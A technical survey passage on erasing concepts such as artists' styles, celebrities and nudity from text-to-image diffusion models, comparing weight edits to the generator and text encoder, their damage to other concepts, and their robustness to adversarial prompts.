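The concept score measures how much of Van Gogh is left in the output and is the sum of the output's first and third components. For the prompt that names him, the edit changes the output from $e_1$ to $e_2$, and the score falls from 1 to 0. A paraphrase that describes his paintings without his name, with the embedding $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, had a score of $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$ before the edit. Its output is now $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and its score is 0.8, four fifths of what the name scored before the edit. The edit removed the first component but not the third, because neither the target nor the preserved concept had a third component, so the ridge term kept the third column of the matrix unchanged.

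For real concepts, Gandikota and colleagues align the last token of the target's name with the last token of the anchor, which is "art" for an artist and an empty prompt for nudity. UCE needs lists of concepts to erase and preserve, but no images. Erasing more concepts does more damage to the model's output on other prompts. When 100 artists from a pool of 1,000 were erased and the rest preserved, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1. Erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and raised the FID from about 14 to 72.

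Later closed-form methods try to limit this damage. SPEED restricts the change $\Delta W = W - W_0$ to the null space of the preserved embeddings, according to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). So $\Delta W c_j = 0$ for every preserved embedding $c_j$, whereas UCE only keeps $\Delta W c_j$ small. *Empty SPACE* repeats a closed-form update until it reaches a sparse matrix, one with many zeros.

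RECE, by Gong and colleagues, addresses incomplete removal. After a UCE edit, it computes the embedding that comes closest to producing the target's old keys and values through the new matrices. It then erases this leftover embedding with another UCE edit and repeats the process, three times for nudity and once for a style. Erasing the leftover embeddings directly ruined pictures of unrelated things, so Gong and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each embedding short, because erasing a short vector changes little. RECE needs the same text as UCE and takes about three seconds.

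RECE searches only for embeddings that reproduce the keys and values of the target's name. In the example above, any embedding it finds is a combination of the first two components, so the third component of the paraphrase remains after every round. Real embeddings are less neatly separated, so RECE may affect more paraphrases in practice, but its search still starts from the name.

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with traces of the target in the rest of the prompt. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the words around "puppy" also carry information about the puppy. When Lu, Wang and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

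The method first applies a closed-form edit to the words around the target. To remove airplanes with "sky" as the anchor, it gives each surrounding word the keys and values that word would have if "sky" replaced "airplane". The target's keys and values don't change at this stage. The embeddings to preserve come from COCO captions.

MACE then trains a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for each target. A LoRA is a weight change written as the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train than a full matrix. The original model generates eight images of the target, and a segmentation model marks where the target appears. Training reduces the attention from these regions to the target's tokens. It focuses on the later denoising steps, because the early steps form a vague face that could still become anyone's. Changing the early steps to remove Bill Clinton could also affect other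 people called Bill.

When there are many targets, adding their LoRAs together makes them interfere with each other. Lu and colleagues instead solve another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that reproduces each LoRA's output on its own target and the original output on general text. This removes up to 100 concepts at once, but each concept needs a separate training run, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes as requiring a lot of computation.

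### The limit of linear edits

UCE, RECE and MACE all end with a new matrix that applies the same linear change to every embedding. In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue that such a change may not be able to protect a wide range of other concepts.

They first prove an upper limit on how much the output of a cross-attention layer can change. The limit depends on the size of $\Delta W E$, the change the edit makes to the keys and values computed from the prompt's embedding $E$. This change has to be large for prompts that contain the target, so that the target is removed, and should be close to zero for all other prompts, so that they are unaffected.

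Lee and colleagues then estimate its size for the other prompts. They treat the token vectors of all remaining concepts as a set of clusters. Cluster $r$ has the share $\pi_r$ of the vectors, the mean $\mu_r$ and the variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. For a single token vector $e$, the expected squared effect of the edit is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W e \rVert^2 = \Bigl(\sum_r \pi_r \sigma_r^2\Bigr) \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 + \sum_r \pi_r \lVert \Delta W \mu_r \rVert^2 .$$

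An edit can make the second term zero by leaving every cluster's mean unchanged, which is roughly the aim of the null-space restriction in SPEED. The first term remains for any edit that changes something, and it grows with the size of the edit, so a stronger removal raises the expected disturbance to everything else.

The result makes damage plausible but does not show how much to expect. A high upper limit allows damage without proving that any occurs. The clusters also vary equally in every direction, whereas real embeddings might vary much less in the direction the edit uses, which would make the disturbance small.

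In the three-component example, suppose the third component stands for swirling skies, and another painter with the embedding $q = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ also paints them. An edit that preserves both $e_2$ and $q$ must also preserve $e_3$, because $e_3 = (q - 0.8\,e_2)/0.6$. Requiring that $e_1$ becomes $e_2$ then fixes the whole matrix, and the paraphrase keeps its score of 0.8. No linear edit can therefore map the name to its anchor, preserve the anchor and the other painter, and also remove the concept from the paraphrase. That requires a nonlinear edit whose change depends on the whole embedding, so that it removes the skies from the paraphrase but not from $q$.

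### Modules that act only on the target

Lee and colleagues do this with a gate $f(E)$, a small network that decides how much of the change to apply. In their Concept Pinpoint Eraser, the change to a layer's keys or values is $\Delta W E f(E)$ instead of $\Delta W E$. Ideally, $f(E)$ would be zero for every prompt without the target, which would leave all other concepts unaffected, but they acknowledge that a perfect gate is not feasible. Their gate uses attention between the tokens, so it can learn to apply the change for "Bill Clinton" but not for "Bill Murray".

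Training uses only text embeddings. One loss trains the module to give the target the keys and values of a replacement, and another keeps the module's output near zero for similar concepts listed by a language model. A gate that is too selective could miss unusual ways of asking for the target, so training alternates between finding embeddings that bring the concept back and updating the gate to block them. When there are several targets, each token receives only the change from the module whose gate is most open.

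SPM, an earlier method by Lyu and colleagues, uses an even smaller module. If a layer computes $Wx$ from its input $x$, the module adds a single vector:

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^{\top} x)\,v_{\text{sig}} .$$

The trained vector $v_{\text{sig}}$ holds the change that suppresses the concept, and $v_{\text{reg}}$ sets how much of it a given input receives. SPM needs no pictures, and its training goal resembles ESD's but uses the prediction for a chosen replacement instead of the one for the empty caption. A second loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original for a sample of other text embeddings, mostly ones far from the target.

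By itself this module is another linear change. SPM adds the dependence on the prompt at generation time, when it multiplies the module's output by

$$\gamma(p) = \max\bigl(\text{CLIP similarity of } p \text{ and the concept},\ \text{share of the concept's tokens that occur in } p\bigr).$$

The prompt "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 with "Van Gogh", but it contains all the tokens of his name, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the module acts at full strength. Without the name, $\gamma$ may fall to the similarity alone, which would weaken the removal for prompts that describe the concept indirectly.

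The original weights don't change, which limits damage to other concepts and lets Lyu and colleagues use the same module in other versions of the generator without further training. It also means that anyone with a copy of the model could delete the module, whereas ESD, UCE and MACE leave no separate part to remove.

GLoCE gates on image features rather than text. It adds a low-rank module whose gate opens only where the target appears, so that the rest of the scene can stay the same. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) classifies GLoCE as training-free but reports that it lowers the quality of concepts similar to the target, called neighbours. That paper proposes a competing method, NLCE, which explicitly preserves them. Any gate can harm neighbours, because a neighbour is by definition a concept that a detector easily confuses with the target.

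### Diffusion transformers

Researchers designed and tested most of these methods on the first generation of Stable Diffusion (*Haste Makes Waste?*, 2026). Newer generators such as FLUX use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction in which to move the noisy grid (the velocity) instead of predicting the noise. They also update the text features from block to block, so a closed-form edit based on the text encoder's output for "Van Gogh" may not match the vectors that a later block receives.

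EraseAnything adapts retraining to these models. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), it trains a LoRA in two alternating stages. The lower stage minimises two losses that remove the target, and the upper stage minimises two that preserve unrelated concepts. Separating the stages avoids fixing a single weighting between removal and preservation in advance, though the two goals still conflict because both stages update the same LoRA.

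Its successor, *EraseAnything++* (2026), uses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ to balance removal against preservation. A small $\varepsilon$ enforces strict preservation, and a larger one allows stronger removal but also more damage to other content; the default is 0.05. General-purpose algorithms for balancing several goals preserved other concepts but removed the target only weakly. The choice of irrelevant concepts also matters a lot. In a test of removing nudity, one alternative way of choosing them left the removal unchanged but made FID and CLIP score almost as bad as with no irrelevant concepts.

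Other work from 2026 changes the training signal. *FlowErase-RL* treats removal as reward optimisation, training the model to raise a score. *FlowErase-OPD* removes several concepts by distillation: the edited model generates pictures and learns from a teacher model's predictions on them.

Removing several concepts at once remains awkward because EraseAnything produces a separate LoRA for each. To compare methods on this task, *Mosaic* (2026) applies MACE's closed-form fusion to the linear weights of a diffusion transformer, and averages EraseAnything's LoRAs with equal weights. Averaging weakens each LoRA's effect, and Lu and colleagues had already found that LoRAs interfere with each other when combined in a weighted sum. A poor result for EraseAnything in that comparison may therefore come from the merging rather than the LoRAs themselves.

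## How is a concept removed by editing the text encoder?

Editing the text encoder changes the vectors that the image generator receives but leaves the generator itself unchanged. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) gives several reasons for editing the encoder. Because the generator's weights stay fixed, pictures should look as good as before, and only their match with the prompt can suffer. Earlier work had found that a better text encoder makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, so making the encoder worse at one concept should weaken the match for that concept. CLIP's output vectors for related things lie near each other, so a small change to the encoder's weights may turn a concept into a similar one. Developers also usually keep the text encoder frozen when they train a generator, and they choose from a small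 number of encoders, so one edited encoder could replace the original in many models.

An encoder edit may also avoid the limit on linear edits to the key and value matrices. A change early in the encoder passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the generator, so its effect can differ from prompt to prompt. In principle, such an edit could remove the swirling skies from images prompted by a paraphrase of "Van Gogh" and keep them when the prompt names another painter. Whether it does depends on which prompts a method uses and where in the encoder it measures the result.

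### One matrix: Diff-QuickFix

Diff-QuickFix, which Basu and colleagues based on their 2023 tracing results, replaces only one matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, in the encoder's first self-attention layer. The layer's other three matrices compute queries, keys and values as in cross-attention, but all from the prompt's own tokens. $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the resulting mix of values into the layer's output.

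The method takes $N$ pairs of captions, one with the target and one with the anchor. Let $k_i$ be the vector that enters $W_{\text{out}}$ at the last token of the target's name, and $v_i$ the output of the old matrix $W'_{\text{out}}$ at the last token of the anchor. The new matrix minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W_{\text{out}} k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W_{\text{out}} - W'_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 ,$$

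which is the same kind of least-squares problem as in LocoEdit and has a solution of the same form.

The calculation takes less than a second and needs no pictures. In 2023, Basu and colleagues removed ten styles and objects with one edit, and the styles of 50 artists with another. They also used the method to update facts. After an edit that replaced Donald Trump with Joe Biden as US president, the CLIP score between the pictures and the outdated fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

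The objective lacks UCE's sum over preserved concepts, so only the $\lambda$ term limits damage to other concepts. The edit also changes only part of what the later layers receive. Each CLIP layer adds its output to its input, so the word embedding of "Gogh" still reaches the later layers unchanged.

This simple edit works well for styles and objects. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested it on UnlearnCanvas. It removed 96 per cent of target styles and 94 per cent of target objects, and retention within the domain was 94 per cent for styles and 98 per cent for objects. It worked less well for nudity. On 931 prompts from I2P, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 24.8 to 7.1 per cent, but the CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. Lee and colleagues suggest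 that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object, because it often arises from a combination of cues such as posture and exposed skin. Remapping the last token of a name is poorly suited to such a concept.

### The first block, with a loss at the last: HiRM

A stronger edit in the same place did much more damage. Lee and colleagues trained the encoder to move the first block's output for nudity prompts towards random vectors. The share of pictures with nudity dropped to 0.75 per cent, but the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187, which means pictures no longer matched ordinary captions.

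Lee and colleagues explain this with the "bag of concepts" that Toker and colleagues found in the early layers. The first block produces basic features that many concepts share, and the later blocks combine them into specific meanings. The same weights process "naked", "woman", "beach" and every other word. Training has to change these weights a lot to produce random vectors for one group of words, which distorts the features of the other words too. The later blocks then receive inputs unlike anything in their training.

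HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection) still changes only the weights of the first block, but it measures the loss at the last block. Let $h_t$ be the vector at position $t$ in the last block for a prompt that names the target, and $T$ the number of positions. One version, HiRM-R, moves these vectors towards random ones:

$$L_{\text{R}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - \kappa\, r_t \rVert^2 ,$$

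where $r_t$ is a random vector of length 1 and $\kappa = 500$ sets the length of the goal. The other version, HiRM-S, moves them towards the vectors $s_t$ of an anchor:

$$L_{\text{S}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - \kappa\, s_t \rVert^2 , \qquad \kappa = 1 .$$

The gradient passes back through the eleven frozen blocks to the first one, and the optimiser adjusts that block's self-attention layer and MLP.

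A loss at the first block fixes that block's output exactly, while a loss at the last block allows any change to the first block's output that the frozen blocks turn into the required result, including one that barely affects other words. This probably explains why HiRM does less damage, although Lee and colleagues do not test the explanation separately. They did test different positions for the loss, always using HiRM-R and training only the first block. The CLIP scores here are multiplied by 100.

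| Where the loss applies | Pictures with nudity (931 I2P prompts) | CLIP score (1,000 COCO captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.8% | 31.0 |
| First block, MLP output | 0.8% | 18.7 |
| Second block, MLP output | 0.3% | 18.7 |
| Third block, MLP output | 0.9% | 18.0 |
| Third block, attention output | 1.7% | 27.2 |
| Last block, MLP output | 13.1% | 30.0 |
| Last block, attention output | 2.5% | 30.1 |

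HiRM uses the setting in the last row, which is the output of $W_{\text{out}}$ in the last block's attention layer. Across five random seeds, the share of pictures with nudity ranged from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent and the CLIP score from 29.6 to 30.1. The gap between early and late positions is therefore far larger than the variation between seeds.

Training needs only the target's name (for nudity, a list of nine terms) and no examples of what to preserve. Lee and colleagues used phrases such as "An image in photo style" as HiRM-S anchors for styles and "Elephant" for objects. Nudity has no obvious anchor, so they calculated one. They subtracted the vectors of prompts without nudity from those of matching prompts with nudity, then subtracted this difference from the vectors of a nudity prompt.

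HiRM-S usually preserves more than HiRM-R. After the removal of a style, it kept 93 per cent of the other styles, compared with 89 per cent for HiRM-R. After the removal of nudity, its FID on COCO was 6.75, compared with 8.05. The start token may contribute to this gap. Each token in CLIP's text encoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start token's vector is the same for every prompt. As written, the sum in $L_{\text{R}}$ includes this vector and moves it towards a random one, which would affect every picture, even those generated from an empty caption. In $L_{\text{S}}$, the target for the start token is the anchor's vector, which equals the original, so the loss keeps it unchanged.

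The edit changes the target's representation in both the first and the last block. Lee and colleagues compared the 50 most active neurons before and after removing Van Gogh. The overlap for Van Gogh was 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last, on a scale from 0 (no shared neurons) to 1 (the same neurons), while the representations of other styles stayed stable.

HiRM is less effective when removing several concepts at once. Lee and colleagues trained a LoRA for each of six styles and averaged them. Removal was 88 per cent, but retention of the other styles fell to 66 per cent. They attribute this fall to the simple averaging, which also causes problems when several LoRAs edit the generator. They also acknowledge that HiRM moves all tokens equally, including those with information unrelated to the target.

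### Several layers, trained through the generator: Few-shot Unlearning

Fuchi and Takagi use the generator itself to train the encoder. They took the idea from textual inversion, a method that teaches a model a new word from a few pictures, and reversed it. Their method, Few-shot Unlearning, starts from four real pictures of the target with captions such as "a photo of Eiffel Tower". It adds noise to the pictures, and the frozen U-Net predicts the noise with the encoder's output for the caption. With $\tau_\theta$ for the encoder under training, the usual diffusion loss is

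$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon(z_t, \tau_\theta(p)) \rVert^2 .$$

Few-shot Unlearning maximises this error, which ordinary training minimises. The gradient passes through the U-Net into the encoder, which gradually stops producing vectors that help the U-Net draw the Eiffel Tower. The error has no upper limit, so training must stop early. Four passes through the pictures are enough for names and five for common nouns. At two pictures per update, this means eight or ten updates, which take seven to eight seconds.

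Fuchi and Takagi's method doesn't require anyone to choose an anchor, the concept that replaces the target. In their examples, the Eiffel Tower became another tower, Snoopy became a dog, Grumpy Cat became an ordinary cat, and a banana became something like other fruit. They see not needing an anchor as an advantage, because a poorly chosen one can bring back part of the target. For example, when UCE replaced Monet with "impressionism", the pictures still looked much like his.

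The outcome depends on the pictures, however. With two pictures, the Eiffel Tower was still visible in some results, and with random noise in place of pictures, it remained clearly recognisable. With four AI-generated pictures, the prompt produced various buildings instead of towers. Similar concepts were slightly weakened. The CLIP score fell from 0.283 to 0.262 for the Tokyo Tower and from 0.286 to 0.281 for a triumphal arch. The method failed to remove "church" and "parachute". Fuchi and Takagi suspect that "church" covers too large a region of the encoder's output space for a small push to get outside it.

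Fuchi and Takagi's choice of layers conflicts with the reasoning behind Diff-QuickFix. They train all twelve MLPs and the last self-attention layer because research on language models had found knowledge there. When they trained only the first self-attention layer, the model still generated Snoopy, whether they changed $W_{\text{out}}$ alone or all four matrices. Training only the MLPs removed him by the fifth pass, and adding the last self-attention layer removed him sooner. Editing layers where causal tracing found nothing can therefore remove concepts, much as Hase and colleagues observed for facts in language models.

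This result doesn't show that the first layer is a bad place to edit. Diff-QuickFix calculates the best new matrix directly, while ten small gradient steps may not change a single layer enough. HiRM trains the first block successfully with a learning rate at least five times as high and many more passes, although it also changes the block's MLP. Fuchi and Takagi's test covers only one cartoon dog and a few example pictures, and it is stronger evidence for editing the MLPs than against editing the first layer.

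### The whole encoder: DES and TEA

The next methods train on whole prompts and move the embeddings of unsafe prompts somewhere harmless. As Xie and colleagues describe it, SafeText uses two losses. One keeps the embeddings of safe prompts close to their original positions, and the other pushes the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their original positions without specifying where they should go. DES (Ahn and Jung, 2025) instead moves unsafe embeddings to safe ones. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *TEA* that DES trains in about 90 seconds but needs a lot of memory for a large codebook, a stored table that the method queries during alignment. Safe-CLIP also fine-tunes the encoder on a large dataset, and AdvUnlearn trains it against adversarial prompts, which takes about 15 hours.

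TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) edits the text encoder to make the embeddings of prompts with the concept indistinguishable from those of similar prompts without it. The edit takes about five seconds and requires a few hundred short texts.

To remove nudity, Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts that describe it and five harmless anchor prompts for each, which makes 250 pairs. One pair matches "woman without clothes near window" with "woman standing by the window in a long dress". Removing a style needs only 20 prompts with five anchors each, and removing a celebrity needs ten.

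A discriminator, which is a small network with two layers, then learns to recognise which prompts the vectors come from. It takes the vector of one token and outputs a number $D(h)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the vector comes from a concept prompt. Write $h_t^c$ and $h_t^a$ for the vectors of the concept prompt and the anchor prompt, and $\langle\cdot\rangle_t$ for an average over a prompt's tokens, leaving out the padding. The discriminator minimises

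$$L_D = -\langle \log D(h_t^c) \rangle_t - \langle \log(1 - D(h_t^a)) \rangle_t .$$

After each update of the discriminator, the optimiser updates the encoder with the opposite goal, so that the discriminator mistakes concept prompts for anchors:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\langle \log(1 - D(h_t^c)) \rangle_t .$$

This loss alone would be easy to satisfy by damaging everything. A preservation loss therefore keeps the anchor vectors pointing in the same direction as the vectors $h_t^{a,0}$ that the original encoder produces:

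$$L_{\text{pres}} = \bigl\langle 1 - \cos(h_t^a, h_t^{a,0}) \bigr\rangle_t , \qquad L_{\text{enc}} = \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{pres}} L_{\text{pres}} .$$

For Stable Diffusion v1.4, the weights are $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{\text{pres}} = 1$. Two passes through the pairs in batches of 32 take about 16 updates, which change only the layers above the frozen word embeddings.

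Farashah and colleagues compute the anchor vectors for the discriminator with the current encoder, not the original one. When they used fixed anchor vectors, the discriminator soon separated the two groups so reliably that its gradients no longer guided the encoder.

TEA also trains on every token in the prompt, even though the two prompts in a pair may differ in only one or two words. The other words also carry traces of the concept, which a loss on the word "nude" alone would leave in place. MACE addresses the same problem in the generator. The same argument applies to the padding after the prompt, but TEA's losses leave it out, although the generator in Stable Diffusion v1.4 receives all 77 vectors, including the padding. The padding vectors still change because the same weights produce them.

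In the standard setting, the average attack success rate on three sets of adversarial prompts fell from 92.6 to 1.1 per cent, and the CLIP score on 5,000 COCO captions fell from 31.45 to 30.72. The table compares several variants to show which choices matter. MMA is the largest of the three prompt sets, with 1,000 prompts, and the table's CLIP scores come from a smaller sample of 1,000 captions.

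| Version | Attack success, MMA | Attack success, average | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93.2% | 92.6% | 31.51 |
| TEA, standard setting | 1.2% | 1.1% | 30.65 |
| Loss only on the words that name the concept | 28.3% | 11.8% | 30.88 |
| Anchors made by deleting those words | 4.0% | 2.5% | 30.65 |
| $\lambda_{\text{pres}} = 2$, $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0.5$ | 11.2% | 5.0% | 30.97 |
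| $\lambda_{\text{pres}} = 0.5$, $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$ | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.01 |

Stronger removal usually makes pictures match ordinary captions less closely. The exact wording of the anchors matters less. In the deletion test, "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach", with no mention of clothes, and the removal still worked. Farashah and colleagues conclude that the anchors describe what counts as safe in general, whereas in UCE they serve as replacements for individual prompts.

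TEA can also remove several people at once, using a separate discriminator for each. After it removed ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a face-recognition program identified them in fewer than 1 per cent of pictures. The program's accuracy on 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8 to 82.6 per cent.

### The risk bound

Farashah and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the edited model draws the concept. They adapt this limit from a result in domain adaptation, the study of models that must work on data unlike their training data.

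Suppose prompts that ask for the concept follow a probability distribution $P_c$, and concept-free prompts follow another, $P_n$. After the edit, the encoder turns them into two distributions of embeddings, $D_c$ and $D_n$. For an embedding $z$, let $h^*(z)$ be the probability that the generator draws the concept from it, given random starting noise. The generator is frozen, so $h^*$ stays the same throughout the edit. The risk on each group of prompts is the average of $h^*$:

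$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_c}[h^*(z)], \qquad R_n = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_n}[h^*(z)] .$$

The difference between the two distributions of embeddings is measured by how well a classifier can separate them. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of classifiers, each of which labels an embedding 1 or 0. The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}} = 2 \sup_{\eta \in \mathcal{H}} \Bigl| \Pr_{z \sim D_c}[\eta(z) = 1] - \Pr_{z \sim D_n}[\eta(z) = 1] \Bigr| .$$

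It is 0 if no classifier in the set does better than guessing and 2 if one of them separates the groups perfectly. The bound is then

$$R_c \le R_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}} .$$

For the proof, choose any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and consider the classifier that outputs 1 when $h^*(z) > t$. The bound requires $\mathcal{H}$ to contain all such classifiers. By the definition of $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, the probability that $h^*$ exceeds $t$ differs between the two groups by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}}$. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral of these probabilities over all thresholds:

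$$\mathbb{E}[h^*(z)] = \int_0^1 \Pr[h^*(z) > t]\,dt .$$

The probabilities differ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}}$ at every threshold, so the averages $R_c$ and $R_n$ also differ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}}$. Intuitively, if nothing can distinguish the two groups of embeddings, the generator can't either, so it draws the concept equally often for both.

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of both kinds of embedding and the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is wrong 45 per cent of the time. For an error rate $\varepsilon$, the difference in probabilities is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, here 0.1. The divergence is 0.2 and the second term of the bound is 0.1. If 1 per cent of pictures from concept-free prompts show the concept, at most 11 per cent of pictures from concept prompts do. To lower the second term to 0.01, the best classifier would have to be wrong 49.5 per cent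 of the time.

TEA's adversarial loss is meant to reduce $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, and its preservation loss keeps $R_n$ small by keeping the anchors harmless. Farashah and colleagues prove that the adversarial training has an equilibrium at which the two distributions are identical and $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is zero. Their proof assumes a discriminator that can represent any function and an encoder that can match the distributions while preserving the anchors. They don't prove that TEA's 16 updates reach this equilibrium. The trained discriminator also receives one token at a time, so it can't distinguish two groups of prompts that have the same mix of individual token vectors but combine them differently.

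### How much the bound guarantees

The bound applies only to the average risk over prompts drawn from $P_c$. A prompt that is very rare under $P_c$ can have a risk of 1 and barely change $R_c$. An attacker looks for such prompts, or for ones that $P_c$ doesn't include, such as strings of unusual words. The bound therefore doesn't predict TEA's low attack success rates, which are experimental results.

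To check whether training reduces the divergence, Farashah and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each prompt at every layer and trained a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from anchors. They then calculated $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, a standard estimate of the divergence, where $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error on new prompts. In the original encoder, the two groups were separable at every layer. TEA lowered the estimate at every transformer layer, most strongly in the last ones, and DES lowered it less. Concept prompts could still be separated almost perfectly from unrelated COCO captions after the edit, so the encoder had not simply made all prompts alike.

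The measurement shows that training moves the embeddings in the intended direction, but it cannot certify the bound. The bound requires an upper limit on $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, and any particular classifier gives only a lower limit, because a better classifier might separate the groups more clearly.

Linear classifiers can greatly underestimate the second term of the bound. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the 50 concept prompts have the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and the 50 anchors have the even numbers from 2 to 100. A linear classifier cuts the line at one point. Even with the best cut, the shares of the two groups on each side differ by only one prompt in 50. The classifier therefore errs 49 per cent of the time, which suggests a second term of 0.02. A classifier that checks whether the number is odd makes no errors, so the true value could be 1, and the bound would then guarantee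 nothing. The set $\mathcal{H}$ has to include the classifiers from the proof, which depend on the output of the whole generator and are not linear.

Averaging also hides other differences between prompts. If a concept prompt has two token vectors, $+1$ and $-1$, and its anchor has two zeros, both averages are 0. A classifier that uses only the averages cannot distinguish the two prompts, but the generator uses each token vector separately, so its inputs are clearly different.

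The comparison with COCO captions also shows how much the bound depends on the choice of concept-free prompts. If COCO captions replaced the anchors as $P_n$, the estimated second term would be close to 1 and the bound would allow almost any risk. This wouldn't mean that TEA fails, because captions about buses and kitchens differ from prompts about people in many harmless ways. The bound is informative only when the two groups differ in the concept and little else, so the pairs have to match closely.

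### An added block: Interpret-then-Deactivate

Interpret-then-Deactivate, the method in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, adds a block inside the text encoder without changing the original weights. The block is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each token's vector as a sum of a few features from a large collection. The method lists the features most active for the target concept, then takes off the list any that also occur in a set of ordinary concepts. For example, "nudity" and "person" share features of the human body, and removing those would damage pictures of people in general. During generation, the block scales down the features still on the list and reassembles the vector.

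The reassembled vector is never an exact copy, so the block could slightly change every prompt. To avoid this, the block applies its change only when the size of the reconstruction error indicates that the prompt contains a target. With 50 celebrities as targets, this error clearly separated them from 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and COCO captions. Removing another concept requires adding features to the list, but no further training. As with SPM, anyone with a copy of the model could delete the block.

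## Which edit works better in direct comparisons?

In most comparisons of encoder edits with generator edits, the methods also differ in their loss, training data and settings, so a better result may have little to do with which part was edited. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, came closest to isolating the effect of the part edited. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two training methods, applying each method separately to the U-Net and to the text encoder.

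### The same training in both parts

The first method is ESD. The second, AdvUnlearn, adds adversarial training, which means training a model against attacks on its current version. Every training step has two levels. At the lower level, the weights stay fixed while an optimiser searches for a prompt $c^*$ that brings nudity back. At the upper level, the prompt stays fixed while the optimiser changes the weights $\theta$ so that the prompt stops working:

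$$\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c^*) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{c'} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c'),$$

where $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is low for a prompt that succeeds. The search starts again at every step because each update of the weights can open new gaps.

Zhang and colleagues first used ESD's loss alone at the upper level. On the U-Net, this made attacks less successful but clearly lowered image quality. They therefore added a second term, which keeps the predictions for harmless prompts $\tilde c$ close to those of the original model:

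$$\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c^*) = L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde c) - \epsilon^*(z_t, \tilde c) \rVert^2 .$$

The harmless prompts come from a retain set of 243 phrases, such as "a photo of a toaster", built from the object classes in COCO. A language model had removed any phrases that might lead to nudity. Training takes 1,000 steps, with five retain prompts per step and $\gamma = 0.3$. When the method edits the encoder, the U-Net stays frozen, but the gradient still passes through it.

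The attack in the final test differs from the one in training.

| Training | Part edited | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Adversarial training without a retain set | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The two AdvUnlearn rows are the best evidence that it matters which component is edited. With the same loss and nearly the same FID, about a third as many attacks succeed against the encoder edit as against the U-Net edit. The two ESD rows are harder to interpret. Attacks on the encoder edit almost never succeed, but its FID of 59 means that ordinary pictures are badly damaged, and a badly damaged model is hard to attack whichever component was edited. For example, two generator edits, EraseDiff and ScissorHands,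 had attack success rates of 2 and 7 per cent in the same test, with FIDs of 233 and 129.

When the encoder is edited, attacks succeed more often against AdvUnlearn (21 per cent) than against ESD (3.5 per cent). But AdvUnlearn produces better pictures, probably because of the retain set. It is unclear whether the attack prompts help the encoder, because the experiment did not include an encoder trained with ESD's loss and the retain set but without attack prompts.

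How much the location of the edit matters is also uncertain, because the encoder's results depend heavily on the settings. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 raised attack success from 13 to 37 per cent and the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300. Attack success was 51 per cent with a retain set built from the classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, when the language model had not filtered the set. Even this encoder edit did better than the U-Net edit at a similar FID (19.09), but the gap in attack success was 13 percentage points instead of 44. Zhang and colleagues report no similar search for the U-Net, where other settings might also have worked better.

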